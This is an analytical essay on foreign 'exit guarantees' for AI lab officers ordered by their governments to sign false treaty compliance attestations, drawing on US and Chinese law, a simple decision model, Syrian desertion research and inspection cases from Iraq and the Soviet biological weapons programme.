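# Exit Guarantees for AI Lab Officers Ordered to Sign False Compliance Statements

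## Compliance statements, state pressure and the cost of refusing

An exit guarantee is a promise that a foreign government makes in advance to a named officer of an AI developer. If the officer's own government demands that they sign a statement falsely claiming the developer complies with an international agreement, and they refuse, the foreign government will get them out, give them legal status, resettle them and ensure they have an income. The idea is part of the study of verification, meaning the tools and procedures that one party to an agreement uses to check that another is keeping it.

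A country that restrains its own AI developers gains little safety if a rival keeps developing AI in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to check compliance with an AI treaty and assumes that well-resourced states are the primary threat to it. That assumption matters a great deal for signed statements, because a company that lies on its government's behalf need not fear the prosecution it would risk by lying to that government.

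At the start of December 2026, no published agreement required personal compliance statements. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence". Its aims are more modest than requiring such statements, and include shared testing practices and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The US Treasury Secretary said after the November summit in Shenzhen that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included even that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

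### Five signatures from different divisions

An attestation is a signed personal statement that an organisation complies with an agreement. The signer, or officer, may be a chief executive or the head of one division, but must be a particular person who vouches for the claim and can be held responsible for it later. A compelled false attestation is one that the officer knows is untrue but signs because their own government demands it.

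Written compliance statements would be useful to a treaty even if inspectors could count chips, partly because some of the restricted activity needs very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster of that size. The people who do such work are easier to list. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter at the frontier in the thousands or tens of thousands, and each of them knows something about what their own team is doing.

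Attestations are also ready now, because a signed statement needs only a form and a deadline. Most of the approaches Scher and Thiergart reviewed need years of research first. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the mechanisms they discussed vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

Scher's paper, which is set against a draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify a ban on certain AI research. Under one of them, multi-party compliance attestation, organisations at high risk of doing banned research would periodically submit statements from several independent employees, for example five or more from different divisions, that no such research is active or planned. The legal model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American accounting law of 2002, which requires chief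 executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's financial reports each quarter. False certification carries criminal penalties, with up to twenty years in prison if it is wilful.

Requiring more people to sign a compliance statement makes it more likely that someone will refuse to sign a false one. If each of five signers would refuse with probability *p*, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5, or about 41 per cent when *p* is 10 per cent. But independence is a generous assumption when a state is applying the pressure, since it can make the same threat to all five and may have a say in who they are.

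Scher ranks attestations sixth of the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations, behind automated code review and resident auditors, based on an informal judgment of costs and benefits. The entry describes them as cheap but "ineffective against a highly competent adversary". It doesn't explain why, but there are at least three possible reasons. A government could run its secret project somewhere else, so that the signers tell the truth as they know it. It could put loyal people in the signing posts. Or it could frighten honest people into signing. An exit guarantee can help only in the last case, since it does nothing about signers who don't know of the violation or are glad to cover it up.

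Automation makes it more likely that officers won't know a compliance statement is false. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. If a small group can direct a large programme of automated research, four of the five division heads may not know about it and so have no reason to refuse to sign.

The Sarbanes-Oxley model is also weaker when the government itself is cheating. Its penalties deter false statements because an officer who signs one may later be prosecuted. When the government has ordered the false statement, an officer who signs is safe at home for as long as that government lasts, while one who refuses is at risk. Scher suggests elsewhere in the catalogue that national leaders publicly declare participation in a secret project a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. An officer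 could cite that declaration when refusing, but a leader who intends to cheat could make it too.

### Refusing, resigning and disclosing

Suppose an officer, Lin, runs the computing division of a large AI developer and is one of five people who sign its compliance statement every quarter. The government has started a training programme that the agreement forbids, and part of it runs on Lin's machines. An official visits and tells Lin that the next statement will go out as usual. Lin has three options other than signing, which people tend to group together as "speaking out".

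Lin can refuse by leaving the signature line blank and telling nobody outside why. Because Lin has disclosed no secrets, the employer and the state see the offense as disobedience, for which the natural punishments are demotion, dismissal, a ruined career, and in some countries much worse. The verifier, the international body or foreign state that checks compliance, receives four signatures instead of the expected five. That gives it reason to ask questions, though the missing signature could also be due to illness or a disagreement over wording.

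Resigning looks safer. Lin gives notice a month before the deadline, cites family reasons, and loses a salary and any unvested shares. In most places, leaving a job is not an offence. Lin avoids signing a false statement, but a successor signs instead, so the statement still carries all five names and the verifier learns nothing unless it tracks departures.

Disclosure, in which Lin tells the verifier what is running and where, is a separate act from both. It is by far the most useful thing Lin could do for the agreement, and also the most dangerous, because the charge becomes passing secrets to foreigners. Lin can disclose after signing the statement, or refuse to sign without disclosing anything.

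In practice, refusal and disclosure are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. A verifier that sees a blank line will want to interview Lin, and Scher's catalogue of mechanisms also includes interviews with researchers. Scher adds that the researcher's home country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. Lin would then have to explain the blank line, or decline to explain it, in front of an official from the cheating government.

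### Where courts are independent

If Lin works in San Francisco, the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) applies. Subdivision (c) forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal rule. Lin is protected even without reporting anything to anyone. An employer who retaliates is liable for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, payable to the employee, in addition to other remedies, and the court may award attorney's fees. The section also protects an employee whose relative refused, and it bars a later employer from retaliating against an employee for refusing in a former job.

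Ten thousand dollars is small compared with what a senior person at an AI developer stands to lose. The larger problem is that subdivision (c) covers only breaches of American law. A false attestation to an international body breaks the agreement, but the subdivision protects someone who refuses to sign one only if a domestic statute or rule also forbids it.

The closest California law is SB 53. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) bars large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained on more than 10^26 operations, from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own published safety frameworks. An employee who refused to help with such a statement would have a good claim under subdivision (c). However, the duty falls on the company, and no individual has to sign. The company pays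 the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The ban also does not cover statements about a treaty. At the federal level, bills that would require independent audits and incident reporting had not yet become law in late November, according to a summary of a post by Tam, in *United States*. A country that joined an attestation scheme would therefore need its own statute against false attestations, and in California subdivision (c) would then protect employees who refused to violate that statute.

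Both laws restrain employers, but the pressure to sign a false attestation starts with a government. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. It also gives way where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer, or where federal law pre-empts it. If the federal government wanted Lin's signature, it could classify the programme, write secrecy into the contract and withdraw Lin's security clearance. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board that hears federal employees' appeals may not review the merits of a clearance decision, and courts have since been reluctant to examine the reasons for such decisions. The developer could then say it dismissed Lin for lacking a clearance, without mentioning the refusal to sign.

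Disclosure has even narrower protection. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or power to investigate. It does not cover reports to a foreign verifier. The California Labor Code covers reports to a broader set of recipients, including public bodies conducting an investigation, but it exempts employers' rules and actions that protect trade secrets. If the programme is classified, the Espionage Act applies. Passing defence information to someone not entitled to it carries up to ten years in prison, and deliberately helping a foreign government carries far more. Congress could also widen what counts as secret. Scher points out that the Atomic Energy Act already classifies nuclear weapons design information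 by default.

Still, secrecy law governs what Lin tells people and does not require Lin to certify something false. A judge who is independent of the official who made the visit can uphold that distinction. In San Francisco, Lin may well lose the job and the clearance, but will probably keep the house, the passport and the freedom to tell a court what happened, perhaps in closed session.

### Where courts answer to the state

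If Lin worked in Hangzhou instead of San Francisco, resigning would not be the mild option. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, counts secret matters in science and technology as state secrets, so a hidden training programme would easily qualify. Staff with access to secrets need approval to travel abroad, and when they leave their posts they enter a control period during which the law restricts both new employment and foreign travel. Resigning could therefore leave Lin out of work and still unable to go abroad.

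China's National Security Law of 2015 obliges citizens to keep the state secrets they know and to give the state security organs necessary support and assistance. The law does not mention attestations, and it is uncertain how a prosecutor would treat an officer who refuses to sign but discloses nothing. But the duty to assist is broad enough that a prosecutor could call the refusal a failure to assist. The penalties for disclosure are explicit. Article 111 of the Criminal Law sets five to ten years in prison for illegally providing state secrets to foreign bodies, and life in especially serious cases. A later article allows the death penalty when the harm is most serious.

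Lin could not count on a judge to distinguish refusal from disclosure. Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told Chinese judges in January 2017 to resist the idea of judicial independence. Disclosing a classified programme to a foreign power can mean prison in both the United States and China. The two countries differ most over silent refusal, which is mainly an employment matter in California but which the Chinese state can choose to treat as a security matter.

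### The four parts of a guarantee

An exit guarantee is outside help meant to reduce the harm an officer faces for refusing. It has four parts. Departure means getting the officer, and usually the family, across the border. Legal status is the right to stay in the haven state, the country that admits and protects them. Resettlement covers housing, money, protection and help starting a new life. Income means paid work, or a payment in place of it, for someone who may never again work at a frontier developer.

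Existing proposals do not quite fit an officer who refuses to sign. Scher suggests asylum guarantees that extend to the family as an incentive for whistleblowers, and the draft superintelligence agreement behind the paper has an asylum clause, but the attestation entry contains no protection for signers. An officer who only refuses has no information to offer in exchange for a visa, so a guarantee would have to be based on the refusal itself.

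The two Lins would need different things from an exit guarantee. The income might be enough for the Lin in San Francisco. The Lin in Hangzhou would first need help leaving China, which secrecy law and now the travel controls of 2026 make difficult, because the other three parts of the guarantee begin only once Lin is abroad.

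## When an officer would refuse to sign

Suppose Lin, an officer at an AI lab in Hangzhou, has until Friday to sign a false compliance statement, and a foreign government has promised to help Lin leave if Lin refuses. Lin's choice depends on how likely the exit is to work and how much signing would hurt. A small model can weigh the two. Its numbers are invented, in arbitrary units of harm, because nobody has measured these harms for a real officer, so they show only how the parts of the model fit together.

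### What signing and refusing cost

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Lin's own cost of lying, such as shame or the knowledge of having covered for a dangerous programme | 20 |
| *d* | Chance that someone later exposes the lie | 0.2 |
| *L* | Lin's loss if that happens, such as prosecution abroad or after a change of government | 50 |
| *P* | Punishment if Lin refuses and fails to get out | 100 |
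| *X* | Cost of exile, after the promised help | 20 |
| *q* | Chance that Lin gets out after refusing | to find |

Signing costs *m* + *dL*, which is 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 30. Refusing costs *X* if the exit works and *P* if it doesn't, or *qX* + (1 − *q*)*P* on average. Lin refuses when that average is lower than the cost of signing:

*qX* + (1 − *q*)*P* < *m* + *dL*

Rearranging gives the lowest chance of escape that Lin would accept:

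*q* > (*P* − *m* − *dL*) / (*P* − *X*)

With the invented numbers this is 70/80, so Lin needs a better than 87.5% chance of getting out. The rule assumes that *X* is below *m* + *dL*. If exile is worse for Lin than signing, Lin will sign even when escape is certain.

An exit has several steps, and all of them have to work. Say Lin must get word to the haven state, gather the family, cross the border and be admitted on the other side. If each step has a 0.95 chance of success, the whole exit has a 0.81 chance, and Lin signs. At 0.97 per step, the total is 0.885, and Lin refuses. A difference of two percentage points per step changes Lin's decision, and it's hard to believe any haven state could estimate its own reliability that precisely.

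Even with a perfect route, Lin gains only 10 by refusing, because exile is a loss of 20 and signing is a loss of 30. If a parent has to stay behind and Lin expects the police to visit, that might add 15 to *X*, raising the loss from exile to 35. Refusing would then be irrational at any *q*.

The Lin in San Francisco faces a much easier choice. If Lin would lose only 10 by refusing and staying at home, in salary and a bad few months, but 30 by signing, Lin would refuse even without an exit.

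Changing other numbers shows where outside help would do most good. If the haven state halves the cost of exile to 10, the threshold falls from 0.875 to 0.78, and the route with four steps at 0.95 becomes good enough. Better resettlement can therefore make up for a riskier journey. Better verification also helps, since doubling the chance of exposure to 0.4 would by itself lower the threshold to 0.75. But if Lin is sure that the lie will never come out, or that the government's protection will always hold, *dL* is zero. Signing then costs 20, the same as exile, so even a certain escape gives Lin no reason to refuse.

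The home government can also change the numbers. Doubling the punishment to 200 raises the threshold to 0.94. A reward for signing worth more than 10 would defeat the guarantee completely, and would probably be cheaper than guarding every border crossing.

### Signing now and leaving later

Lin could also sign on Friday and leave in the spring. Refusing draws attention immediately, whereas an officer who has just signed looks reliable and can wait to leave until a conference abroad or a family holiday. Some officials in past weapons programmes went along with the deception first and left later.

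Call the chance of getting out later *q2*. Signing first costs *m* for the lie, plus exile or punishment depending on how the later attempt goes: *m* + *q2X* + (1 − *q2*)*P*. This leaves out the chance of exposure while Lin waits, and it assumes that the haven state doesn't hold the signature against Lin. On those assumptions, waiting beats immediate refusal when

*m* < (*q2* − *q*)(*P* − *X*)

With *m* at 20 and *P* − *X* at 80, waiting is better for the officer only if the later chance exceeds the immediate one by more than 0.25. If the chance is 0.6 now and 0.95 in the spring, the officer's expected loss is 52 from refusing now and 44 from waiting.

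Once Lin has lied, though, leaving no longer avoids the shame of it. Signing once and staying for good costs 30, less than either alternative, so Lin would need another reason to leave. A quarterly statement provides one. If Lin expects to sign twice, staying costs 20 + 20 + 10 = 50, and leaving after the first signature costs least. Expecting to lie twice also makes immediate refusal more attractive, lowering the threshold from 0.875 to 0.625. This calculation assumes the second lie is as painful as the first. People often get used to lying, which would make the effect smaller.

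Waiting harms the agreement because the verifier receives a false signature in the meantime and has no reason to ask questions. A haven state that promises help at any time makes waiting safer, and so may delay the refusals it wants. One remedy is to narrow the gap between *q* and *q2*, for example by requiring officers to sign in person in a third country. Lin could then refuse after crossing the border, although the home government could still keep Lin's family behind.

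### Leaving and speaking up

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of this kind of choice. People who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and readier to complain. Officials have applied the book to their own careers. George Kenney, who resigned from the State Department over American policy in Bosnia, said it had shaped his views, according to The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017).

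The model above treats refusing and leaving as a single act, but an officer can do either without the other. In Hirschman's terms, leaving the signature line blank is voice, if a faint form of it, and fleeing abroad is exit. According to The Intercept, Anthony Lake and three other aides quit Henry Kissinger's national security staff without publicising their reasons, which was exit with very little voice. Lin's quiet resignation would be the same.

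Hirschman worried that exit can drain an organisation of the people most likely to complain. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, he suggested that those who run a lazy monopoly may want to create limited ways out for critics who make them uncomfortable. A cheating government could similarly encourage doubtful officers to resign in March, keep them in the country under secrecy rules, and replace them by the June deadline with people more willing to sign. A guarantee open to anyone who leaves an AI developer would make this easier. It would be better to tie the guarantee to the refusal to sign, and to cover officers whom the government removes from the list of signers shortly before a statement is due.

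The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. In his later reflections on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman wrote that he had wanted to persuade economists of the importance of voice, and that it could complement exit and sometimes replace it in fixing failing organisations. This suggests an option for Lin that the model lacks. With a guarantee, Lin could object privately before Friday, and the official would have to consider what happens if Lin disappears. The official might drop the demand, but he might instead take Lin's passport, so it is dangerous for Lin to object privately first.

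*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, a more recent formal treatment, takes a bleaker view of loyalty, in which actors who appear loyal stay quiet because they are powerless. An officer with no exit is in the same position. If *q* is zero and *P* is 100, Lin signs whether the statement is true or false, so the signature gives the verifier no information. A credible guarantee would make the signature informative even if no officer ever used the guarantee, because the verifier could reason that Lin might have refused.

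### Five signers facing the same threat

The value of that reasoning depends on how much the signers' decisions depend on one another. If five signers decide independently and each has a 0.1 chance of refusing to sign a false statement, the chance of at least one refusal is 0.41. If the verifier is initially 80 per cent confident that the developer complies, and officers always sign true statements, five signatures raise its confidence to about 87 per cent.

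Now suppose that the five officers always make the same choice, all refusing one time in ten and all signing otherwise. The chance of at least one refusal is then only 0.1, the same as for each officer alone, and five signatures raise the verifier's confidence to just 82 per cent. Real officers would fall somewhere between these two cases. For instance, the government might threaten all five severely half the time, so that nobody refuses, and mildly the other half, so that each independently refuses with chance 0.2. Each officer's average chance of refusing is still 0.1, and the chance of at least one refusal is 0.34.

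The five officers face the same threat and depend on the same border, which the government can close to all of them at once. The first refusal might encourage the others, but it also gives the police reason to watch them.

Research on soldiers supports the same conclusion. Albrecht, Koehler and Ohl (2016), political scientists who did fieldwork on the Syrian civil war, concluded that desertion is best understood as something soldiers coordinate with the people closest to them. Soldiers already had opinions about whether the risk was worth taking, but their networks persuaded them to act. If persuasion works this way among signers, refusals would come in clusters. For a given average refusal rate, clustering makes it less likely that anyone refuses, although persuasion might also raise the average.

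Albrecht and colleagues also found that being able to interpret information mattered more than having it. This is a problem for a government that plans only to publish its guarantee. Lin may have read the whole guarantee and still not know whether to believe it. Hearing from a former colleague who had used it would probably help Lin decide more than the text would.

Even talking to colleagues about refusing is risky. *For Money or Liberty* (Ohl, Albrecht and Koehler, 2015) describes a Syrian deserter who told fifteen fellow soldiers of his plan. Only one joined him, and the others cited security concerns or expected to be discharged soon. The government also offered rewards for information on likely deserters. Five officers who each want others to refuse with them may never find out that they all feel the same way.

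### What Syrian deserters reported

The Syrian research is useful because it covers officers as well as conscripts, and because both, like the signers, had to weigh a government's orders against a dangerous exit. Ohl and colleagues drew on interviews with about 90 former military personnel in 2014 and 2015. They distinguish desertion, which means leaving without permission, from defection, which also means joining the other side. They cite an estimate that up to 100,000 soldiers had deserted by July 2014, yet the chain of command held. An army can keep fighting after losing thousands of people, but a statement that needs five signatures is incomplete if one officer refuses, at least until the government finds a replacement.

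The findings on what officers would lose by leaving fit the model fairly well. Senior officers had the most to lose and rarely defected. One officer listed a good salary, several cars and a beautiful farm among the things he would lose by defecting. *The Political Economy of Defection from the Syrian Army*, a conference paper based on 65 structured interviews, similarly concluded that officers weighed economic losses when deciding whether to defect, while ordinary soldiers acted on grievances. A division head at an AI developer, with a large salary and unvested shares, is in a position more like the officer's than the soldier's.

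The survey answers are harder to interpret. Ohl and colleagues report that 82 per cent of volunteers and half of conscripts had worried about supporting their families when deciding whether to leave. But they all left, so the worry did not stop them. Almost all emphasised moral and ethical reasons for going, which in the model means a high *m*.

Several colonels described something very close to a broken exit guarantee. One who went to Jordan received two salary payments from Saudi Arabia and then nothing. Another started on 475 Jordanian dinars a month, about $670, but his pay soon fell to 150 dinars. A third said that Arab governments had encouraged officers to defect in 2011 and 2012, but that defectors received $600 and then faced extreme hardship. He said that officers still in Syria saw how the defectors lived and decided to stay.

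The risk that a haven state will break its promise raises *X* even if the state never does so. Suppose Lin's loss from exile is 20 if the state keeps paying and 50 if it stops. A one-in-ten chance of default raises the expected loss to 23 and the threshold to 0.91. At one in three, the expected loss from exile equals the loss from signing, and the guarantee is useless. As the colonel's account shows, how a haven state treats its first arrivals affects whether later ones believe its promise.

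It is unclear how common such promises were. The three researchers say in Good Authority that no respondent reported being offered money to desert or defect, while about 15 per cent had been offered cash to stay. The colonels' accounts of payments and encouragement are hard to reconcile with the lack of reported offers to leave, unless the officers understood the promises as support after arrival and not as payment for leaving. None of these accounts describes a written promise made in advance to a named person, so the Syrian evidence can't show how well such a promise would work.

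The biggest challenge to the model comes from Albrecht and Koehler (2018), who interviewed deserters living in Turkey, Jordan and Lebanon. They found that neither safe havens nor the opportunities created by fighting could explain why they deserted. Moral grievances built up over time, but fear for their own safety was a more effective trigger. If that applies to AI officers, a high *q* might have much less effect than the model predicts.

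There are two reasons not to take the finding that far. Everyone in the study had reached a haven, so we can learn little from it about what would have happened without one. The model can also accommodate fear, because danger at one's post makes staying more harmful. If staying exposed Lin to a further 30 units of harm, the threshold would fall from 0.875 to 0.5. Still, it's easy to make a model fit after the fact, and the fit shouldn't reassure a haven state. Syrian soldiers could die if they stayed, whereas Lin would be signing a form in an office. The trigger that Albrecht and Koehler identified would be missing, and the haven state would have to use the guarantee to persuade someone who is safe for the moment.

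The most relevant people are officers who disliked their orders and stayed, but researchers learn about them mainly from those who left. *Online Appendix*, a methods note for a study of Syria, Bahrain and Yemen, explains how hard such people are to find. The researchers used snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests the next, and the Syrian military personnel they interviewed had all left the military and were living abroad. This method tends to find people who know one another, and it can't easily reach officers still serving in Damascus.

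In News Deeply's *A Botched Mass Defection*, a deserter describes trying to organise a group of defectors at a checkpoint with 80 soldiers in April 2012. The colonel in charge did not oppose the revolution but would not defect because he feared for his family. The colonel later died in an ambush. In the model, he is an officer with a large *m* and an even larger *X*, and a safe route for himself alone would not have changed his decision.

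### Loyalty, belief and fear for colleagues

The model has no separate term for an officer's opinion of the secret programme. An officer who believes that the rival country is cheating too, and that only the programme protects their own, might feel a duty to lie for it. If *m* falls from 20 to 5, signing harms the officer less (15) than exile would, and no guarantee would change the decision.

Evidence from Colombia suggests that belief can matter a great deal in whether people leave an organisation. *Why Rebels Stop Fighting* examines more than 19,000 reported deserters from the FARC, a guerrilla movement, between 2002 and 2017. As the FARC declined, its material rewards, ideology and ability to coerce members all weakened, and desertion rose. A leading AI developer with state backing and a secret programme would be strong in all three. The comparison is loose, because guerrillas and division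 heads live in very different conditions, but it suggests that an exit guarantee would attract more officers from a failing programme than from a successful one.

Loyalty to colleagues can weigh on an officer even if the escape goes perfectly. The questionnaire in *Online Appendix* asked Syrian respondents whether leaving had felt like betraying the other soldiers in their unit, and whether they had felt a duty to stay. Lin might feel a similar loyalty to the deputies whom the police would question the next morning. Refusing would harm them whether or not Lin gets away, so the harm is subtracted in full from the margin of 10. If Lin puts it at more than 10, Lin signs.

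Loyalties can also pull the other way. Hundman and Parkinson (2019) argue in *Rogues, degenerates, and heroes* that military officers interpret orders according to their positions in several social networks, and that an order can expose tensions between those networks. Lin might be a loyal employee, a citizen, a parent and a member of a research community that regards the banned work as reckless. The demand to sign could force Lin to choose among people Lin had never had to rank before.

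A haven state could reduce Lin's fear for colleagues by extending the guarantee to Lin's closest deputies. That would make it easier to refuse, but more people would have to move at once, and more people could give the plan away.

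## Cases of staff ordered to deceive inspectors

Governments have ordered technical staff to mislead international inspectors, and some of those staff later got out and described what they had done. Three cases resemble Lin's: Iraqi weapons scientists in 2002 and 2003, managers in the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the director of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory. None of these people had an exit guarantee, but the Iraqis came closest, because the UN Security Council had allowed inspectors to take scientists and their families out of the country.

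### Iraq, 2002–2003

Iraqi scientists were expected to tell inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons, many of them in 1991 without inspectors present. Iraqi officials had lied about this before. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that ran the later inspections, reports that Iraq admitted in the mid-1990s to concealment and deception in all its weapons programmes, especially the biological one. When inspectors returned in November 2002, they wanted to question scientists with no Iraqi official in the room.

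*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441*, adopted that month, gave the inspectors unusual powers to interview people. Under paragraph 5, UNMOVIC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled nuclear questions, could interview anyone they chose, inside or outside Iraq, without an Iraqi observer. They could also help interviewees and their relatives leave the country. The inspectors could use these powers at their own discretion, so Iraq formally had no veto.

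But the resolution contained no procedure for getting anyone out. TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported that UNMOVIC planned to start inviting scientists to Cyprus within days, but that nobody had specified where the interviews would take place or how the families would travel. In January, *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003), a post based on a Washington Post report, said that Iraq would not let its scientists leave.

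Most scientists in Baghdad would not speak to inspectors alone. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in late January that all 11 people asked so far had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or meeting at Iraq's monitoring directorate, according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003). A joint statement published by the IAEA (2003) describes a team that went to a former nuclear facility to interview one person privately. The person declined to speak alone, and the interview went ahead with an Iraqi official in the room.

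The number of people who had changed their minds reached three by early February, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). A week after that report came out, Blix (2003) put the figure at ten in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives the final count.

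| Count as of (2003) | People asked for a private interview | People who agreed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | 11 | 0 | UN News |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 | UNMOVIC |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 | Blix |
| 18 March, when inspectors left | 54 | 14 (interviews held) | Arms Control Association |

The scientists seem to have talked when their government wanted them to, so the rise in acceptances is not good evidence of growing defiance. Iraq had promised on 20 January to "encourage" people to accept private interviews, and it announced the first three changes of mind just before Blix arrived for another round of talks. Seven of the ten acceptances came in the week before 7 March, when an American invasion was close and Iraq was trying to look cooperative.

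The nuclear inspectors had a similar experience. The British Iraq Inquiry quotes the IAEA's account of interviews with 17 people, who at first refused to meet inspectors without an Iraqi observer. They later agreed to come alone if the interview was taped, and eventually two spoke in private without a tape. So many probably wanted a recording because it would have let them prove to the security services that they had said nothing wrong. The IAEA still found most of the interviews a significant help.

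Nobody was taken abroad for an interview. At the end of February UNMOVIC was still examining how to do it, and on 7 March Blix said he intended to request interviews abroad shortly. The IAEA settled its arrangements before inspections stopped, but too late to use them. The inspectors left 130 days after the resolution was adopted. An officer who has to sign a statement every quarter would have faced at least one deadline in that time without being able to use their legal right to leave.

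Blix's caution explains some of the delay. He told reporters in December 2002 that his commission would not abduct anyone and was not a "defection agency". An inspector can't force a witness to board a plane, and an inspector who tries to recruit witnesses for a foreign government gives the host country a reason to stop cooperating. Blix still thought interviews abroad could be valuable. In March he told the Council that undue influence was difficult to rule out inside Iraq and that interviews elsewhere might rule it out.

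There is little direct testimony about what the scientists feared. UNMOVIC's review says inspectors had to phrase questions carefully, because an interviewee who made a mistake or accidentally embarrassed the regime could be in danger. Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, claimed in January 2003 that Saddam Hussein had ordered the killing of any scientist who cooperated, along with the scientist's family. The claim is plausible, but it came from a government that was also relying on false information from an Iraqi defector known as Curveball.

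Iraqi scientists had also seen what happened to Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries. He fled to Jordan in August 1995, returned the following February after he was promised a pardon, and was dead within days.

News agencies reported that on 25 January 2003, the day of the IAEA's helicopter trip, a man stopped a UN vehicle in Baghdad, climbed in and shouted "Save me!" UN guards handed him over to the Iraqi authorities. There is no evidence that he was a weapons scientist, but a scientist who heard the story would have had good reason to doubt that inspectors could protect anyone who approached them without an appointment.

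Fox News' *Bill Gives Iraq Scientists Safe Haven* describes a bill by Senators Joseph Biden and Arlen Specter that would have offered refuge in the United States to as many as 500 weapons scientists and their families if the scientists gave information about Iraq's programmes. The Senate passed it by voice vote in November 2002, just before adjourning for the year, but the bill died when the House did not act.

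Its supporters tried again with a new version, backed by five senators from both parties (Congressional Record, *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003*, 2003). It offered permanent residence to scientists who had shared information with the US government or were willing to, and the Senate passed it unanimously on 20 March, a day after the war began (Agres, *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists*). The bill went to the House on 24 March (U.S. Congress, *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003*, 2003) but never became law. Throughout the inspection period, no Iraqi scientist could rely on an American statute for a visa.

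Both bills had a flaw that matters for signers. They rewarded information, and an honest Iraqi scientist in 2003 had hardly any to offer. Blix reported in the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) that inspectors had found no evidence that the weapons programmes had continued or resumed, and American investigators later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles left. A scientist who flew to Cyprus and said so would have looked uncooperative, so the terms gave scientists a reason to invent a hidden factory to get a green card.

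The fact that nobody left also doesn't show that the regime successfully protected a lie, because on the central question there was no lie to protect. The low number of private interviews is weak evidence too, since talking alone to foreigners was dangerous whether or not a scientist had anything to hide. If honest and dishonest scientists refuse at the same rate, an inspector learns nothing from a refusal.

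In a smaller falsehood, Iraq's 2002 declaration gave an incomplete account of where staff had destroyed bulk biological agent. UNMOVIC's review notes that Iraqi scientists admitted to another site only when American investigators interviewed them in 2004. By the investigators' account, the scientists had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid of what he would do if he found out. Out of fear, they kept the site secret until after his regime fell, even though the truth would have helped Iraq's case with the inspectors.

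The most recent Iraqi case that involved both a large lie and a departure was Kamel's defection in 1995. UNMOVIC's review says that Iraq's declarations became much longer and more detailed after he defected, and that most of what they contained later proved accurate. Iraq was apparently trying to disclose the information before he could. His defection deserves only part of the credit for exposing the lie, because inspectors had already uncovered the biological programme that year. He is also a poor model for Lin, because he had been one of the people giving the orders.

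### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it ran through Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Its staff had orders to say that they made vaccines and studied how to defend against disease.

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He had no promise of asylum, but he was senior enough to travel, and in October 1989 he went to Paris to deal with a supplier of laboratory equipment. He decided not to go home. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the Canadian embassy turned him away before the British accepted him. An advance promise to a named person could have prevented this failure.

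Pasechnik ran his institute for years, and there is no public record of his refusing an order to conceal its work. He waited until he was in a foreign city to tell British intelligence that the programme was far larger than Western governments had believed.

After his disclosure, Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied it. The Soviet government eventually let a joint team visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek (then Kanatjan Alibekov), Biopreparat's first deputy director, oversaw the preparations. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he describes how staff cleaned the laboratories, removed incriminating equipment and rehearsed cover stories, and how the hosts used up the visitors' time with long drives and meals.

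The staging worked badly, partly because Pasechnik had told the visitors what to look for. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, a staff member told the British inspector David Kelly that the laboratory was working with smallpox, which the institute's managers then denied. The disclosure was probably a slip and not a protest, but it came during a rehearsed deception, from someone who had no way to leave. The visitors went home convinced that the programme was offensive, and the Soviet government continued to deny it.

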